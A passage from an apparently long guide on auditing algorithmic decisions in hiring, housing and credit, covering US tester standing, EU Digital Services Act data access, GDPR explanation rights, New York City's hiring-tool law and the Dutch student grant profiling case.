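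If a leasing chatbot falsely tells a live tester that nothing is available, the tester is in much the same position as Coleman. An invented job applicant has no legal rights, and the researcher who made up the applicant would struggle to claim the injury because the employer didn't reject the researcher. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted that testers could sue over job discrimination, but those testers were real women who had applied in person. A correspondence test is therefore more useful as evidence for a real applicant or a government agency than as the basis for the auditor's own suit.

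Later rulings have made tester suits harder:

- *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) held that breaking a statute is not enough for damages without a concrete harm. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the false alerts.
- *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) concerned a disabled woman who sued hundreds of hotels over missing accessibility information without planning to stay at them. The court dismissed the case as moot and left the question of her standing open.
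- *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The court called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend it.

*Havens* is still the law, but after the 2024 ruling, a group that pays for an audit can't claim that cost as its injury. It has to show that the discrimination directly interfered with services it already provided. It is safer to sue together with a real person whom the system turned away, as Open Communities did with Elizabeth Richardson in the leasing chatbot case.

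Federal agencies have withdrawn from many of the cases that software audits could support. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC instructed its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from its equal-credit rules, and HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its own disparate-impact regulations.

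These changes matter less for a name test, where a difference in callbacks is evidence that the employer treated two people differently because of race. They matter more for software that never receives an applicant's race but rejects one group more often because of a postcode or a game score. People harmed by such software now get less help from the government, but they can still bring their own lawsuits against employers, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal it. Mobley's case against Workday is one example.

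Testing has also lost federal funding. In February 2025 HUD cancelled 78 grants to 66 fair housing organisations, which use such grants to investigate complaints and run paired tests. A federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the grants restored in March, but lifted the order in April after the Supreme Court ruled for the government in a similar dispute over education grants.

### The cost to the people tested

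A legal audit can still treat people badly. Federal rules for research on people allow an ethics board to waive the usual consent requirement if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Wilson had obtained an ethics board's approval for projects of this kind. Campaign groups and newspapers generally don't need such approval.

Sandvig and colleagues note that an audit is also unusual because its aim is to show that the people studied behave immorally or even illegally, and that many published audits don't mention telling those people about the audit afterwards.

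Audits also take up recruiters' time. If recruiters spent one minute on each of the 83,000 applications in Kline's audit, they would have spent almost 1,400 hours, not counting some 20,000 attempts to contact people who didn't exist. Real applicants may lose out if an invented one takes a place on a shortlist, so auditors should decline offers quickly. Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every false profile and vacancy that it was not real. This notice would save readers time and probably wouldn't affect a ranking program, but it would spoil an audit of an employer whose recruiters read the applications themselves.

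## What European law allows testers to do

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) divides audits into two kinds. In a "Bobby" audit, the auditor checks a known rule, like a policeman looking for badly parked cars. If a flight website claims to list flights by price, the auditor looks for a more expensive flight listed above a cheaper one, and a single case disproves the claim. In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor has no known rule to check. If the site says only that it sorts flights by "relevance", the auditor collects many rankings, builds a model that imitates them, and studies the model to find out which factors affect the ranking.

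Le Merrer and his colleagues, who concentrate on French law, think a Bobby result should carry as much weight as evidence collected by hand, because anyone can repeat the search. No court had yet ruled on a Sherlock result, but they expect it to carry less weight because it describes an imitation of the site rather than the site itself. Two equally accurate imitations of COMPAS, for instance, disagreed widely about how much race mattered.

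Finding no violation proves less than finding one. If a site breaks its rule in 2% of searches, a tester who runs 100 random searches still has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no violation.

Bobby audits carry more legal risk than Sherlock audits because they often use existing data, such as real people's CVs, while Sherlock auditors can invent their inputs. If the auditor had no right to use the data, a judge may refuse the results. A correspondence test combines features of both, since it uses invented applicants to check a known rule, that an applicant's name should make no difference.

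An auditor without permission from the law or the company may be liable whatever the audit finds. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who learned of wrongdoing through their work. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that this excludes most outside researchers.

### Situation testing in France

European lawyers usually call paired testing "situation testing". The leading French case came from tests that the campaign group SOS Racisme ran at nightclubs. In 2002 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held that criminal judges can't exclude a party's evidence merely because the party obtained it illegally or unfairly. They have to decide how much it proves.

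In 2006 the French parliament recognised testing in the penal code. Under Article 225-3-1, refusing someone a job, home or service because of their origin is a crime even if that person applied only to expose discrimination. As in the US, the provision suits live testers better than correspondence tests, because an invented applicant is not a victim.

Criminal courts admit tests readily, but they also require the most proof. The prosecution must show that the defendant intended to discriminate, and the burden of proof never shifts to the defendant.

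In a civil case, the claimant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination. The defendant must then prove that it had other reasons. A 2017 amendment made clear that a defendant can be liable to testers if the discrimination harmed them.

French civil judges used to generally exclude evidence that a party had obtained unfairly, which made it difficult to get a test admitted. Le Merrer and his colleagues describe an exception for evidence that is necessary and proportionate, and advise auditors to choose the design that violates the fewest rights. The Cour de cassation relaxed the general rule in December 2023, and a civil judge can now admit unfairly obtained evidence if the claimant can't prove the case without it and the intrusion on the other side's rights is strictly proportionate. An auditor who used fake accounts should therefore be ready to explain why volunteers with real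 ones would not have worked.

### When the defendant has to explain

EU directives require all member states to shift the burden of proof in this way in civil discrimination cases. No set number of tests automatically shifts the burden. If a landlord offers a viewing to only one of two matched applicants, the test proves different treatment on that occasion, and the judge decides whether this suggests discrimination. If the landlord says that someone else took the flat between the two enquiries, a third enquiry can check this, as a third application could have done in the iTutorGroup case. The claimant doesn't have to show whether a person or software made the decision.

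Courts can hold a defendant's secrecy against it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average across a relatively large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the employer hired, but that a judge may take into account the employer's refusal to give any information. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's software for ranking its riders discriminated indirectly, and noted that the company had not shown how the software worked.

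A test can help someone who really wanted the home. In 2020 a Berlin court awarded €3,000 to a man with a Turkish-sounding name whom a large housing company had turned down. He had applied again under an invented German-sounding name, and the company invited him to a viewing. He did not need a law like the French one that protects testers, because the invented applicant served only as a comparison.

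A person who never wanted the job has a weaker claim than a genuine applicant. In *Kratzer* (2016), a German case, the Court of Justice held that EU employment discrimination law does not protect someone who applies only to be rejected and claim compensation. The court added that such a claim could be an abuse of rights. A tester who wants to expose discrimination has a different aim, but an employer would probably still cite the ruling.

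### Research access to the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers rights to data from online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These include LinkedIn, Booking.com and Zalando, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Employers' own careers sites and banks' loan software are not among them, so the DSA helps little with most of the hidden decisions that field audits study.

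Article 40 creates two kinds of access. Under Article 40(12), a platform must give eligible researchers data that is already public on its site, without undue delay. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They can use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

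Article 40(4) covers internal data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, which checks the project and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The detailed rules are in a delegated act, a kind of secondary EU law. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the act in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October.

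The delegated act gives A/B test results as an example of data that researchers may request. These records could show directly whether a platform assigned prices at random, which the Instacart volunteers could not establish. But the platform knows who is asking, so fairwashing is still a risk.

### The fine against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision, which US lawmakers published. For five months after the duty to provide data access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It had three employees working part-time on requests, and steered rejected researchers towards paid access, where an equivalent service cost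 at least $5,000 a month.

The Commission decided that platforms can't reject researchers seeking public data for lacking a university post or living outside the EU. It also found that a contractual ban on collecting public data independently was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Eligible researchers can therefore scrape public pages without asking first. Marsh and Seiling warn that X may still detect and block these researchers, who would then have to prove that they qualify.

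X agreed in an action plan to make access free and to change its terms on scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). National regulators, meeting as the European Board for Digital Services, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. But the Commission accepted it in July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out. X is also trying to have the fine overturned, and in September the US government announced it would join the challenge (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

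Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. TikTok told TechInformed that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, and that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in "direct tension" with data protection law. In November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

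### Suing for data in Berlin

Researchers have also gone to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, wanted data from X on Germany's February 2025 election. The Berlin Regional Court first ordered X to provide it, then lifted the order in May. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, the judges accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA but found the case not urgent enough for an emergency order because DRI had waited too long to sue.

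DRI moved faster before Hungary's 2026 election. X rejected its request on 12 December 2025, and DRI sued five days later. The regional court, with a different judge, ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a company based in Ireland. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court reversed this and ordered X to provide public data until 30 June, without quotas. It rejected X's arguments that DRI was an activist group and that only individuals could be researchers.

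Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, call this the first time a court anywhere has recognised such a right. They work for DRI and the group that supported its lawsuit, and they acknowledge that the ruling, an emergency order, does not bind other German courts. Being able to sue at home matters because litigation is expensive in Ireland, where most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters. Peers, in an October 2026 update, still lists private enforcement of the DSA as unsettled in EU case law.

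### Whether fake accounts are protected

No provision of the DSA expressly protects a researcher who opens an account in an invented name. The X decision concerns the collection of public data, and permission to do that does not clearly extend to lying to get an account. It is also unclear whether a feed personalised for one account counts as "publicly accessible".

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, argue that it should. They used sock puppets (fake accounts) to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49% of the posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks. The researchers would not have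 known what was missing without the sock puppets.

This is a good argument for protecting sock puppets, but no court or regulator has adopted it. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised only to stop forbidding scraping by contract, which gives researchers no positive right to scrape. Article 40 provides only data, so it can't replace every experiment that uses fake accounts.

### Personal data

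The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, and it applies even when testers only collect or read that information. Invented applicants have no data protection rights, but the recruiters who answer them do, and so do the people whose posts appear in a test account's feed.

An auditor needs a legal basis for using people's personal data. A public university can often rely on its public research task. A campaign group would usually rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the audit is necessary and that its purpose outweighs the effect on those people. The auditor must also collect no more data than the audit needs, keep it secure, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. The law gives extra protection to information about race, health or political opinions, so guessing the politics of thousands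 of real users requires a stronger justification than counting ads.

People normally have a right to know that someone is using their data. An auditor doesn't have to tell them if doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, but this exception only covers data obtained elsewhere, such as from scraped pages, not data collected directly from the person, such as a recruiter's email. National exemptions for journalism and academic work may help, but they vary. For most hiring audits, the auditor can reduce the problem by keeping only the employer's name, the time and the outcome, and deleting the recruiter's details.

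GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In France, collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or illegal means is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

In the Hungarian election case, X called DRI's data protection measures inadequate, but the Berlin court was satisfied with a plan that described how DRI would secure the data and limit access to authorised staff.

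### Contracts and database rights

EU law may restrict copying even when the data isn't personal, such as hotel prices. It gives a database's maker a separate right if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The maker can stop others from copying a substantial part, or from repeatedly copying small parts in a way that harms its interests. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), a dispute over a search engine that copied job advertisements, the Court of Justice held that copying infringes this right only if it threatens the maker's ability to recover its investment. An audit that records job ads to measure bias, without offering them to jobseekers, should rarely pose that threat.

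A database without this protection can be harder to scrape legally. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the court held that the directive limits contract terms only for databases it protects. The owner of an unprotected database can therefore ban scraping in its terms of use, subject to national contract law.

A 2019 copyright directive lets universities and other research organisations copy protected works and databases for automated analysis if they have lawful access, and a contract can't override this right. Journalists and campaign groups generally have to rely on a weaker exception, which a website's owner can opt out of. Neither exception entitles anyone to an account. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that the legality of audits that breach terms of service remains uncertain, despite some rulings in auditors' favour.

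### The United Kingdom

The UK shifts the burden of proof in discrimination cases much as EU countries do, and its version of the GDPR imposes similar duties on auditors. But the DSA does not apply there. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers can make regulations that give researchers access to data only for research into online safety, which may not include studying whether a platform shows job ads mainly to men.

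The UK also did not adopt the 2019 copyright directive. Its own copyright exception lets anyone with lawful access, not only research organisations, copy works for non-commercial computer analysis, even if a contract forbids it. However, the exception does not cover the separate database right, so a British auditor copying a large job site has less protection than a university in the EU.

Inventing an applicant is unlikely to be fraud in England and Wales. The Fraud Act 2006 requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it or risk losing it. An auditor who declines every interview has no such intention. An invented loan application is riskier, because the auditor would have to convince a court that they never meant to take the money.

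## Checking outside inferences against notices and records

A field audit produces an inference, for example that an employer's software rejects people with career gaps. To check it, an auditor needs evidence of how decisions were actually made. Most of that evidence comes from notices that companies publish, answers to legal requests for personal data, and files that a regulator or court obtains. These records describe the decision more directly than a test can, but the organisation under suspicion usually wrote them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for instance, Workday supplied the information about which employers had switched on the disputed features.

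### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to tell candidates when they use certain hiring or promotion tools. An independent auditor must check each tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results online. The summary gives impact ratios, which compare each group's selection or scoring rate with the highest rate of any group.

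DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out which tools the law covers. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and the employer must rely on its output alone, weigh it more heavily than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. A knock-out question about a forklift licence probably falls outside this definition, as does a score that a recruiter treats as one of several equally important factors. Two employers with the same tool can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

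For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the notices and audits in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a dedicated job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

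Employers who posted nothing may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Some may have broken the law, perhaps because they hadn't heard of it or didn't want to publish a bad result. Others may have complied by emailing the notice to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for any jobs. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

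The absence of a posted audit is therefore very weak evidence that an employer doesn't use a tool the law covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of employers use such a tool and one in ten of those posts an audit. Out of 200 employers, 190 post nothing, and 90 of those use a covered tool. Finding no audit lowers the chance that an employer uses a covered tool only from 50% to 47%.

When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. The remaining employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, so a field audit of its New York vacancies would not detect them.

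A good impact ratio in a published audit is weak evidence that a tool treats groups equally, though a bad ratio deserves more weight. Only nine of 386 published ratios were under 0.8, the level below which the four-fifths rule suggests a problem, but employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Although the law sets no minimum ratio, a low one could help someone sue. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The published reports also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small. Employers may pool their data with other users of the same model, and Bommasani and colleagues' analysis shows how pooling can hide large gaps.

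More reports have since appeared. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024, but nobody knows how many there should have been.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller concluded that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did not have an effective system for enforcing the law.

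The department relied on complaints, so the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, in effect a small field audit of the city. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, though these are not proven violations. The findings concern companies that had published something, so they don't show how many employers that published nothing broke the law.

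The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help inspectors check an employer's claim that its tool is out of scope, because they could watch a recruiter use it. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Notice duties in late 2026

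California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and some other matters. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to start giving people notice before using them and a right to ask how the system reached a decision. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by leaving the decision to someone who understands the software's output, considers other information and has the power to change the result. Separate California rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Those records could be more useful to an investigator than the notice.

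Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with duties to tell people about the use of AI in important decisions and to explain refusals. The legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law that would apply from 1 January 2027. Anyone relying on it will need to check which version is in force.

In the EU, the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that affect them significantly. The AI Act will also require employers and lenders to disclose high-risk systems that only assist a human decision. That duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed it to 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer whose recruiters genuinely review a tool's scores may have no specific duty under either law to tell applicants that the tool helped reject them.

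### Asking for one's own data in Europe

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. If the organisation made a solely automated decision with serious effects, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to answer. An auditor who used invented applicants needs a real applicant to make the request.

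Companies could once easily avoid the second part by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing the case saw that this would leave OQ unable to get an explanation from either company. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made a decision.

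The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". By the same reasoning, a supplier of hiring software might have to explain a low rating that nearly always leads to rejection.

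The applicant may still have to show how heavily the lender relies on the score. People who know their scores could compare results. If a bank refused 49 of 50 applicants with low scores but few of those with high scores, that would be some evidence of heavy reliance. However, a loan officer reading about the same debts might also have refused most of the low-scoring applicants.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court suspected that this information was wrong, because it showed her to be a very good credit risk.

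An expert appointed by that court listed what the woman would need to check the answer: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list, the woman could look for cases that contradict the stated rule.

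The Court of Justice ruled that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula alone is not enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result may be. An auditor measures the same thing by changing one attribute at a time, so the company's explanation can be compared directly with the audit's results. A company that claims the information contains a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

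The word "actually" makes a false explanation unlawful, but a company can still satisfy a customer with a plausible one if she has only her own file to check it against.

### Pooling workers' requests

Workers can learn more by combining their files. Worker Info Exchange, a British nonprofit founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, helps drivers request their data and pool it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford, used data from 258 UK Uber drivers, covering 1.5 million trips. It found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after the company introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, and that Uber took more than half the fare on some trips.

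A single driver could not have established this, because one person's pay also depends on when and where they work. The researchers knew roughly when the system had changed, so they didn't have to search the data for a break. But the drivers were volunteers, and other things changed in the same years. Trip records show what drivers were paid, but not how the software calculated the amount.

Pooled requests are less common in studies of dismissals, where each driver's case differs and the main dispute is often whether a person reviewed it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the review was more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions.

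American drivers have had less success. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies 39 employment cases by how much evidence the workers or investigators could obtain. It records that drivers who challenged deactivations by Uber and Lyft had no access to evidence and lost. The iTutorGroup case, with full access, ended in a payment. These outcomes fit the idea that access to evidence helps people win, but arbitration clauses blocked the drivers' claims, and better evidence might not have changed that.

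### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used software to look for students who were only pretending to have moved out. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that simple rules gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then decided whom to investigate.

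DUO did not record students' ethnic or migration background, so journalists asked lawyers about their clients and published the results in June 2023. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an investigation that DUO commissioned from a nonprofit, 367 of the lawyers' 376 clients in these cases had a migration background. In Rijksoverheid's *Brief over de disproportionele vertegenwoordiging van studenten met een migratieachtergrond* (2023), the education minister called this a particularly worrying sign. According to a later letter from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), the minister immediately stopped the risk-based checks and had DUO select students at random instead.

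The lawyers' figure was alarming but hard to interpret. It covered only students who had gone to a lawyer, and depended on what Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) describes as last names and assessments. Better data came in May 2024, when Statistics Netherlands supplied the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients as group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to compare students with a non-European background with students of Dutch origin:

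| What happened in 2014 | Rate for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The software rated the student high risk | 2.0 times as high |
| Staff chose the student for a home visit | 6.2 times as high |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as high |

The software accounted for the smaller part of the disparity, so an audit of the score alone would have missed most of the problem. Even among students the software had rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The staff's instructions may have contributed, since they excluded student houses from home visits and drew attention to students living with relatives.

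The official data also left open whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more or less often than others. DUO had checked only 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. At misuse rates of 3.6% and 3.8%, those samples contained about 25 cases in all, too few to compare groups.

### Whether students could have found it themselves

A student who received a home visit could not know whether other students were getting them too. Invented students would not have helped much, because claiming public money for them would have been legally dangerous and the score did not use names.

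A survey of real students could have detected the difference in visit rates. DUO made 3,769 home visits in 2014, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background* (2023), enough to reach about 1.5% of the roughly 249,000 students who received the grant that year. The estimates by Holstege and colleagues imply that roughly 19% of the students had a non-European background. If staff chose those students 6.2 times as often as everyone else, the visit rates were about 4.7% and 0.8%. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, detecting that gap with 80% power requires about 260 students from each group, or somewhat more with a test designed for rare events.

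A student union could have run such a survey, provided it sampled students at random. An open appeal for people with bad experiences would have produced a figure skewed in the same way as the lawyers' figure. Even a good survey would have shown only that the visits were unequal, not whether the score or the staff had caused the inequality.

Outsiders could also have predicted the direction of the software's bias without testing it. The three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings. Lower-level vocational students and students living near their parents were more likely to have a non-European background, so a score that penalised both was likely to affect that group more. Yet the disparity went unnoticed for more than ten years, and Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO about it. However,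 the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* had reported in 2023 that DUO ignored warnings about discrimination in its fraud investigations.

Holstege and colleagues later tried to find the affected students without any data on their background. Their program sorted the 2014 students into three clusters. In one, the risk-scoring software had rated 50% of students high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the others, and an estimated 41% of that cluster had a non-European background. The method could help an auditor decide where to look. But the clusters came from the same three inputs as the risk score, so a high-scoring cluster is unsurprising. The program also needed the agency's own records.

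The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. DataGuidance reports that the data protection authority found that the profiling had broken the GDPR.

### From a field test to the files

Suppose an auditor's test applications suggest that a Dutch employer's software rejects anyone with a career gap of more than six months. The auditor should write down that rule, and the outcomes it predicts, before seeing any records. Otherwise the auditor can easily find a pattern in the results that fits whatever the employer says.

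A real applicant who was rejected can ask the employer what data it used, whether a person took part in the decision, and what would have changed the result. The request should come after the test, because it may alert the employer. If the employer denies making an automated decision, the applicant can take the test results to the data protection authority, which can demand files that an individual would not get.

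The most useful records are the tool's settings, its scores, and a log of who opened each application and when. The recruiters' review hardly mattered if they reversed two of the tool's 3,000 recommendations to reject, but it clearly mattered if they reversed 600. Opening times are less reliable, because a recruiter may have left an application open for five minutes without reading it.

Now suppose the employer says its real rule is to reject anyone with less than two years' experience. If all the test applicants with gaps also had little experience, both rules fit the results. The auditor needs applicants for whom the two rules predict different outcomes:

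| Test applicant | Employer's stated rule | Auditor's suspected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' experience, one-year gap | Pass | Reject |
| One year's experience, no gap | Reject | Pass |

If the first kind of applicant keeps failing and the second keeps passing, the explanation is false or incomplete. But the employer may have changed its system after receiving the request, so new tests can't prove how the system worked before.

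If the employer still has the original test applications, an authority can look up each one by its invented name and see whether a rule, a score or a recruiter rejected it. For example, if the auditor had attributed 100 rejections to software and the log shows that recruiters made 30 of them after reading the file, then the test was wrong about those 30. The auditor can use that error rate to judge the test's reliability, and the authority has a more accurate account of how the employer makes decisions.
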